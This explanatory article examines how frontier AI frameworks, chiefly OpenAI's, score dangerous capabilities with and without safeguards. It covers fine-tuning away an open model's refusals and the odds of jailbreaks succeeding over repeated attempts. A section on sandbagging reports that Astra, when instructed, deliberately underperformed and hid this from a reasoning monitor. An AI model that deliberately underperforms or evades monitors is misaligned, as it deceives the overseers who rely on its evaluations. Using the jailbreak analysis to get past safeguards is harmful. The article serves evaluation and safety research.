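# Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation capability scores in frontier AI risk frameworks

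## What the two scores are and where they came from

A pre-mitigation score is the result of testing an AI model for a dangerous capability with its safeguards absent or switched off. A post-mitigation score is the result of the same test with the safeguards in place. OpenAI introduced the pair in December 2023 as two columns of a scorecard. The pre-mitigation column determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft, and the post-mitigation column determined whether the company could release it.

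Both terms come from frontier frameworks. A frontier framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, describes the level of each that requires it to act (a capability threshold), and commits to what it will then do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each takes its own approach but that they share several parts, including conditions for halting development and an intention to avoid underestimating models' capabilities in testing. Developers first wrote such frameworks as voluntary commitments, and some now also serve to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as a public summary of its safety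 framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### One model in two versions

A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model, or a person working with one, performs a task relevant to severe harm. In the biological tests of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers question the model on five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. They also check whether it can use tools directly, such as to order precursor materials online. Other tests measure how much a model helps people. One sample test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) compares trained biologists' success at writing instructions for developing a biological agent when they have only a search engine and when they also have GPT. The difference between the two success rates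 is the model's contribution.

A safeguard is any measure for stopping a model from causing severe harm in use. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers), monitor accounts for misuse, or restrict access to customers it trusts. Most of these leave the model's underlying ability intact. That ability is in the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers without the classifiers or account monitoring. The copy keeps the effects of refusal training, but a thief can often undo them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

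A customer and a thief therefore face different versions of the same model, and the same test can give different results on each. In one of the sample tests from 2023, the model tries to buy more server space. With extensive supporting software, the version without safeguards might succeed more often than a set rate while the version with safeguards fails. That failure is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but not about a thief's, because the thief has the version without safeguards.

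### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI announced its plan for a framework in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit and published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It credited other organisations with publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, a kind of frontier framework that METR first proposed. OpenAI's framework covered catastrophic risk, defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

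The company chose four categories to track:

- cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long chains of actions unaided, up to copying itself or doing AI research.

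Each category had four levels, low, medium, high and critical, which OpenAI described by what the model can do or help someone do. A model at the low CBRN level is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. At medium, it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. At high, it gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. At critical, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle itself once connected to the equipment. OpenAI called these boundaries speculative and expected to move them. A rise in any single category was enough to trigger a duty.

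The scorecard had a row for each category, another for "unknown unknowns", and columns for the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. OpenAI planned to fill both columns by running the same tests on different versions of the model. For the pre-mitigation column, testers would write prompts to get the best performance out of the base model, the version not yet trained to behave as an assistant. They would also fine-tune versions for the specific misuse being tested, with no mitigations in place. Drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, added software or further training is called elicitation. For the post-mitigation column, testers would repeat the tests with the safety measures on, again looking for the worst case they knew how to produce. OpenAI intended to repeat the tests often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever the effective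 computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

In this document, "mitigation" covered not only refusals and limits on who may use the model, which are safeguards in the ordinary sense, but also containment measures that make a model harder to steal. The later practice of treating safeguards and security controls separately makes the two columns easier to follow.

In 2023, OpenAI published a template scorecard with the letters X and Y in place of percentages. It rated cybersecurity and CBRN as low both before and after mitigation, while persuasion and autonomy fell from medium to low. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* that the tests were all illustrative and that OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard itself. The template is good evidence of how the company meant the two scores to work, but it doesn't tell us anything about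 a real model.

Three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines, turned the levels into duties.

| Decision | Score that governs it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | Post-mitigation | Only at medium or below |
| Developing the model further | Post-mitigation | Only at high or below |
| Hardening security against theft | Pre-mitigation | Required at high or critical |

The limits for release and further development are one level apart, so a model can meet one but not the other. If a model scored critical before safeguards and high after them, OpenAI could keep developing it but could not release it, and would have to guard it closely throughout. If better safeguards then lowered the post-mitigation score to medium, OpenAI could release the model but would still have to guard it closely. A drop from medium to low, like the one in the template's persuasion row, changes nothing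 under these rules, because a medium score already allows release and does not require hardened security.

The pre-mitigation score also determined when OpenAI had to work on safeguards, which the table doesn't show. Once a model's pre-mitigation score reached high, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to find measures that brought the post-mitigation score down to medium. Forecasts counted because some protections, especially security, take a long time to build. A pre-mitigation score of critical also required dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks of that severity unless someone explicitly instructed it to.

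### A model rated high for persuasion

In an example from OpenAI's 2023 framework, the testing team reports that a newly trained model has a high pre-mitigation level for persuasion. The framework defines a high level as the ability to produce content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections dramatically. A medium level, one step down, means content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper.

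The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company group that reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Its chair accepts the new level, so OpenAI now may not release the model until safeguards have brought the post-mitigation level to medium or lower. It must also secure the model against anyone who would want to steal this particular one, probably including foreign disinformation groups. The company's leadership agrees to the plan, and the board of directors does not use its power to overrule it.

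The teams then build the safeguards and keep testing both versions. The pre-mitigation level remains high, but the post-mitigation level is medium. An outside audit confirms the medium level, and OpenAI clears the model for release.

The security duty still applies at that point, because the pre-mitigation score that triggered it has not changed. A disinformation group that copied the weights would get the model that scored high, whereas the medium score describes what the group could get by opening an account. OpenAI's scorecard needed both columns, the pre-mitigation one to show that the model had to be guarded and the post-mitigation one to show when it was fit for release.

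The framework's other worked case shows how the pre-mitigation score can rise without any change to a model's design, because testers get better at finding out what the model will be able to do. The testers discover a much more effective way of prompting, redo their projections with it, and find that the next model will probably reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI must then either have safeguards ready that hold the post-mitigation level at high or below, or stop developing that model.

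### Test result, capability level and risk

In these documents, "score" can mean a test result, a capability level or a judgement of risk, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

A test result is a measurement, such as the share of laboratory questions a model answered correctly or the number of hacking challenges it solved, under stated conditions. A capability level is a conclusion drawn from many such measurements. Nobody tests directly whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so testers measure proxies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A result that reaches one is a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then makes what the company calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and it can ask for slower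 and more expensive studies before it decides.

OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A "High" rating can therefore mean either that OpenAI found that a model has a certain ability or that it decided to proceed as if the model did.

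Risk concerns how likely severe harm is and how large it would be. That depends on the model, but also on who has access to it, what they want and what stands in their way. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the capability level, how harm could occur and how effective the safeguards are. It also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible, which no test of the model itself could reveal. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards.

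OpenAI's 2023 framework conflated risk with capability. It used the terms "pre-mitigation risk" and "post-mitigation risk" but defined every level by what a model could do. The difference matters most for restricted access. OpenAI gave release only to trusted parties as an example of a mitigation that could potentially bring a model back to medium. Restricting access can greatly lower the risk without changing the test result, because a model answers a test question the same way whether its developer has ten vetted customers or a hundred million unknown ones.

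### The end of the two-column scorecard

OpenAI dropped the two-column scorecard on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the scorecard was replaced by a Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work, and the Safety Advisory Group reads both before it assesses the residual risk. OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels but removed Low and Medium because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work. It also removed persuasion, the category in its own worked example, from the framework, so persuasion no longer has a level.

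OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation column because it had come to see re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as a flawed way to judge safeguards. It kept the distinction behind the two columns, and still tests for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, which is in effect the pre-mitigation score. High capability still calls for stronger security, and release still depends on the safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent and mostly critical assessment, credited the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. The objection has merit. A post-mitigation score of medium was a crude standard, but an outsider could at least ask whether a model had met it. The new requirement, to "sufficiently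 minimize" the risk, leaves far more to the judgement of the people applying it.

The 2025 version was still in use in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. That level describes only the model's ability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The designation triggered OpenAI's requirement for stronger safeguards on Astra's release, but those safeguards are separate from the capability level.

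## Measuring what a model can do without safeguards

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity after testing what the model could do with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers face. The score on such a test depends on how the testers prompt the model, which tools they give it, how long they let it work and whether they train it further. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same test, so a developer needs a rule for choosing which score to use.

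### The best result an adversary could get

A pre-mitigation score is the best result that a given adversary could get from the model without its safeguards, using any elicitation method within that adversary's means. OpenAI aims to measure this in its 2025 framework, under which tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. A threat model describes who might cause harm and how.

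Some notation helps here. Let E be the set of elicitation methods within the adversary's budget, which covers money, computing power, skill and access to the model. Let s(e) be the model's average score on the test when someone uses method e. The model's true ability, for that adversary, is

C = max s(e), over every method e in E.

Nobody can try every method. Testers try a smaller set, T, and measure

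M = max s(e), over every method e in T.

If the adversary could use every method in T, then M cannot be larger than C, because the adversary could use whichever method gave testers their highest score. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on the true one. Testers cannot calculate the difference between the two, known as the elicitation gap, because it depends on methods they haven't tried.

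Suppose the level of concern is 60%, and a tester's three methods give 35%, 48% and 52%. The maximum, M, is 52%. This is below the level of concern, but it doesn't show that the model can't reach that level on the test, because a fourth method might have given 64%. If one of the three had given 64%, the tester could have stopped, because the model would have reached the level and trying more methods could only raise the maximum.

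Developers often use their tests to rule out a capability, which is a problem if the testing was weak. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, treats poor performance on hacking exercises as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for real attacks. That inference is sound only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well, since poor elicitation may also explain a low score.

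A pre-mitigation score can also be too high. Testers may use methods that the adversary lacks the resources to use, or report the highest of several noisy results. The model may also have seen the test material during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra had to exploit a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra failed, recalled a different V8 flaw from a later year and used that one instead. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on this set of tasks partly reflected exposure to old vulnerabilities, and built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

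### From an adversary to a score

Testers start by choosing the adversary, because that choice fixes E. A novice with a chatbot account and a state laboratory with a copy of the weights can use very different methods, so the same model has a different C for each.

OpenAI's framework also specifies which version of the model to test. The 2023 plan used base models and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The 2025 text starts from the model the company intends to release, run at its highest settings. It calls for a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

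Refusals matter because automated tests usually mark them as wrong answers. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra had 60 multiple-choice questions on making biological weapons, many of them about tacit knowledge, which people learn in the laboratory rather than from papers. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all those responses as successes, the score rose to 90.00%. On a single pass through the questions, those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out all 16 would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold.

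OpenAI's correction counts every question Astra refused as a correct answer. OpenAI describes the result as a conservative upper bound, but it is one only for the effect of refusals, because the correction doesn't account for better prompts or tools. The correction can still rule out refusals as the reason for a low score. In an open-ended test on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it raised Astra's score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the threshold of 54%.

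With a helpful-only model, evaluators don't have to guess what a model can do without safeguards, but this version is not always the most capable. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher score, as the definition requires.

Test results also depend on a model's tools and scaffold, the software around it that lets it run commands, keep notes or divide up a job. For one assessment, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra source code, debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task), and barred themselves from offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, so a test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build lacked some of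 the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra. It used different targets, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but anyone who saw only Irregular's would have formed a lower estimate of the model's capability.

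OpenAI's two frameworks differ most on fine-tuning. The 2023 version included it for every model. The 2025 version makes it depend on the access an adversary is likely to have, and gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as its example. The newer version is more exact about refusals, settings and scaffolds, but it requires less fine-tuning. For a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, the adversary is in effect a customer who gets past the refusals. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them, so a score measured without fine-tuning may understate the capabilities a thief would have.

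Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for this:

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single try, and α is 1 when tries are independent and smaller when they fail together. By one estimate, gpt-oss, an OpenAI model from 2025, would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might accept that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

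Finally, testers compare the result with a threshold they set before seeing it, so that the score cannot influence the threshold. For a virology test, OpenAI used 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert in SecureBio's sample of 36, and Astra scored 55.78% before any correction for refusals. The thresholds for OpenAI's newer tests of biological design have less support. OpenAI says that they are difficult to set, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

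### The gpt-oss fine-tuning study

OpenAI carried out the fine-tuning step in full for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, data on harmful tasks and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

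The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and performed as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

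The biology scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols. Compared with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, it scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the study's other three main biology tests. It scored roughly the same as o3 on four further tests with SecureBio.

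In cybersecurity, the training had little effect. The score on professional-level challenges stayed within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues give three plausible reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't use its browser 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too early, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to correct. They also had the model imitate successful solutions and choose the best of several possible next steps, but gained at most four percentage points.

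OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. That conclusion is much better supported than one based on the released version, whose score of zero on the weapon-making questions measured only its willingness to answer. However, it covers only the methods OpenAI tried in 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several untried methods, including larger and more varied training sets, more elaborate scaffolds and restoring biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune rival open models in this way. The comparison therefore understates what the rivals can do and, if anything, exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

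### How much elicitation changes a score

Wallace and colleagues gained little by giving their models more computing power during the test, but newer models have responded very differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. They measured computing power in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Published tests often stop a model after 16,000 to a million tokens per task, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 to 30 million on most benchmarks and up to 100 million in cybersecurity. They let a model summarise its earlier work when it reached the limit on how much text it could process at once, and on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity they let it submit up to 999 answers.

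Larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics, expert knowledge and some software tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and that success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to 10 million. AISI also reports that no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

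Newer models usually gained more from the large test budgets than older ones did. A developer that keeps its test budget fixed across models will therefore tend to underestimate the capabilities of its latest model the most, and may mistake fast progress towards a threshold for slow progress.

Some of these gains depended on the testers telling the model whether it had succeeded, as they did in the cyber tests. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't, but less so for biology, where a novice might wait weeks to learn that an experiment had failed. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

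Larger budgets do not always raise scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains for one model on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. But its experiments used budgets of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, and AISI saw some tasks solved only above 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, though unevenly, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive security benchmark. The size of the elicitation gap depends on the model and the task, so testers cannot correct for it by adding a standard margin to every score.

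Developers can at least publish how they elicited the capabilities they measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some tasks far more than changing the model version did. A score is therefore hard to compare with any other unless it is reported with its token budget, tools and number of attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers owe the public a capability figure labelled as a lower bound and published with the conditions that produced it.

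### Models that underperform on purpose

Better tools and larger budgets help only if the model tries to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, could keep M far below C however many methods the testers tried.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Astra. It instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring model then checked the reasoning each had written before answering for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also instructed the models to avoid detection, the monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On an internal software-engineering test, it flagged none of Astra's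 deliberate failures. OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitor, which can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. This caught almost nothing from either model on WMDP, and 2.1% of Astra's attempts at concealment on the engineering test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

OpenAI had told Astra to underperform in all these tests, so the results show that it can do so, not that it is inclined to. When the instructions mentioned only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, Astra did not try to hide that it was underperforming on WMDP. The system card reports no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed without being told to in the tests that set its capability levels.

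The result still casts more doubt on some of those levels than on others. A model can score below its true ability, but it cannot fake a working browser exploit, so the result does not undermine Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. It casts more doubt on the findings that Astra fell short of Critical in biology and of High in AI self-improvement. Astra's accuracy on WMDP dropped by 16 points when it was instructed to underperform, while its corrected score on the protocol test was less than nine points below the threshold.

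OpenAI's 2025 framework gives testers two ways to respond to sandbagging. They can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored if it had tried. Fine-tuning on correct answers is one possible elicitation method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a more precise one, which intervenes on selected attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. On models instructed to underperform, this method recovered more accuracy than fine-tuning did, and its results varied less from run to run. On one model, it did better with four worked examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen.

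Even a thorough fine-tuning study might fail to reveal what a model can do if the model resists the training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never attempts the dangerous task. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines this possibility in a simulation of the biology set-up that Wallace and colleagues used.

### Filtered data, open weights and trusted access

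The phrase "with its safeguards absent" is easy to apply to a classifier, because a tester can switch it off. It is harder to apply to training data filtering, which OpenAI lists as a possible safeguard, because a developer that removes dangerous material before training has no unfiltered version of the model to test. Under the definition, the score depends on what the adversary could put back. If no affordable method restores the missing knowledge, the model lacks it, and its pre-mitigation score should be lower. If the adversary can restore it through web searches or further training, the tester has to do the same before recording a score.

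OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini has similar general ability, but its data was not filtered this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, which suggests that the filtering had little effect on what gpt-oss could do. The comparison is imperfect because the models were built separately, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. The study also did not test one method in E, which is to put the removed documents back.

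An open-weight model's safeguards last only until someone trains them away, which Wallace and colleagues did with one additional stage of training. Against an adversary with those skills, the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores are the same. When a better scaffold appears, a developer can retest a model it hosts on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, while better elicitation keeps increasing what people can get it to do. The case for thorough elicitation before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

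Some published figures fit neither column of the 2023 scorecard. OpenAI says that some of the Astra cyber results in its September announcement reflect the access customers get through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than the default configuration. The announcement doesn't explain how that access differs from a model with no restrictions. Such a figure is a post-mitigation score for Daybreak Blue customers, but a lower bound for an adversary with an unrestricted copy, because any remaining refusals or blocks could only have lowered the score. The ambiguity does no harm here because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical anyway. If the same configuration had scored just under a threshold, the result would not have been good enough evidence that the model was below it.

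SecureBio's virology result for Astra is a similar hybrid. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the test, but the version SecureBio used still had its refusal training. SecureBio excluded refused questions when calculating the 57.8% it reported.

### Choosing the right adversary

One can object that this effort exaggerates the danger. Few people have a seven-figure computing budget or a company's training system, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, who by definition have neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. A score obtained this way seems to describe a novice with the resources and expertise of a sophisticated laboratory.

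The objection is strong for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's service. A novice cannot retrain such a model at will, so a developer that restricted its product because of a fine-tuned score would be guarding against the wrong person. The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because one skilled group can remove the refusals, add specialist training and publish the result for any novice to download. People have already released "uncensored" versions of many open models.

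The right adversary to assume depends on what the developer is deciding. When deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer should assume the strongest group likely to modify them. For security decisions, it should assume whoever might steal the weights, who could also fine-tune the model. When deciding whether to offer the model to customers, it should assume a user who has the tools and settings on sale and finds a way past the refusals. E differs among these adversaries, so the same model can have a different pre-mitigation score in each case without any score being exaggerated.

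McFadyen and colleagues recommend that developers publish capability as a curve against the computing power that testers allowed, rather than as a single point. The high-compute end of the curve indicates what a well-resourced group could achieve, and the low-compute end indicates what someone with little money could achieve.

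## Measuring what safeguards take away

Most people who try to misuse a hosted model will encounter its safeguards. The post-mitigation score should measure how much dangerous capability those people can still reach. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun each capability test on the safeguarded model, so that the drop in score would show how much capability the safeguards had removed.

### The same test on two versions

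In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on the weapon-making questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline.

OpenAI published a similar comparison for Astra in 2026, when it checked whether the model's safeguards hindered defensive security work. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the same tasks with and without Daybreak Blue, the access programme that relaxes some safeguards for vetted defenders. The tasks included writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw, and red-teaming, an authorised attack on a system to test its defences.

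| Task | Model | Completed without Daybreak Blue | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Cyber red-teaming | Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but anyone who saw only the results without Daybreak Blue would conclude that it is slightly worse than its predecessor at writing exploits. Daybreak Blue keeps some blocks in place, so the results with it are not full pre-mitigation scores either. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, even with Daybreak Blue access.

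The two versions score about the same on tasks that are unlikely to trigger refusals. OpenAI tested Astra on predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals, and graded the answers against unpublished laboratory results. Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version scored 0.45, both far below the indicative threshold of 0.75. The large gaps in the table come from what the safeguards blocked and provide very little information about either model's underlying capabilities.

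### The flaw in re-running the test

In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" without explaining the flaw. AI Lab Watch explained it in a footnote to its assessment. Safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's refusal training. Capability tests use direct questions and usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the low score shows that the model declined the test's wording, and a determined user would try other wordings.

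As before, C is the best score an adversary could get from the model without safeguards, and M is the best score that testers found. Let P be the best score the same adversary could get with the safeguards on, using any jailbreak within their means, and let N be the score from the re-run. The safeguards lower the adversary's best score by C − P, but testers measure M − N. Because M is a lower bound on C and N is a lower bound on P, M − N can be larger or smaller than C − P.

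Suppose a model's true score without safeguards, C, is 70%, and testers measure 64%. With the safeguards on, the model refuses nearly every question and scores 2%, but a patient user with a good jailbreak could still get it to score 60%. The testers would report a drop of 62 points (from 64% to 2%) when the real drop is 10 (from 70% to 60%).

Under the 2023 plan, OpenAI asked testers to look for the worst case, and a tester who did so would have tried to get past the refusals before recording a score. But the result would then have depended mainly on the tester's skill at jailbreaking, which a set of biology questions isn't designed to measure.

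A re-run can also understate the effect of safeguards. If a developer bans an account after ten suspicious requests, or admits only customers whose identity it has checked, the model's answers to the test questions stay the same. The test also misses a kind of misuse that no single question would reveal. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI describes a user who combines individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts into a harmful whole.

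A low score also doesn't show whether a safeguard is precise or crude. A model that refused every request about security would do very badly on a hacking test, but it would also be useless to people who fix security flaws in software. OpenAI noted that some of the high jailbreak-resistance scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Astra, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

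### Ten attempts at a 91.5% refusal rate

Developers can measure refusals directly. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures describe single attempts, so they don't measure how often an attacker who tries repeatedly would succeed.

If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, then

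chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − rⁿ

For Astra, with r at 0.915 and ten attempts, the formula gives about a 59% chance that at least one attempt is not refused. The table below applies it to both cyber figures and to Astra's 98.2% refusal rate on the most severe biological jailbreaks.

| Refusal rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber) | 41% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
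| 91.5% (Astra, cyber) | 8.5% | 59% | 99% |
| 98.2% (Astra, severe biology) | 1.8% | 17% | 60% |

To keep the chance of a success within ten attempts below 5%, a model would have to refuse about 99.5% of the time.

The 59% chance of a success in ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. That is probably a poor assumption, because attempts by the same person tend to fail for the same reasons. Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to hacking exercises that allows for this by replacing n, the number of attempts, with n^α. If α were 0.5, the chance would fall to about 25%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published a value of α for Astra's refusals. The refusal rate also has sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval from OpenAI of 88.4% to 94.4%. Even if the attempts are independent, that puts the ten-attempt figure anywhere from 44% to 71%.

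The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread over the prompts. An 8.5% average could mean that every prompt has an 8.5% chance of working, or that 8.5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who tries ten different prompts has about the same chance of at least one success in both cases, but the chances of further successes are very different. If a project needs five harmful answers and each prompt works 8.5% of the time, the chance of getting all five on the first try is less than one in 200,000. If the attacker has found a prompt that always works, and that also works on other requests, the remaining four answers take almost no effort. OpenAI gives particular attention to these universal jailbreaks for that reason, and expects some to exist for any model of this type.

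The comparison between the two models also needs care because, according to OpenAI, the attacker models that wrote the prompts had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore likely to do badly, and its 59% is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary misuse. Astra's 91.5% measures its resistance to attacks designed for its predecessors. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result stronger evidence of general robustness, but an attacker who studied Astra itself might succeed more often.

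OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. Suppose a classifier missed one in ten harmful answers. If the classifier and the refusals failed independently, an attempt would succeed 0.85% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would drop from 59% to about 8%. If the same prompts defeated both, the chance would stay at 59%. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

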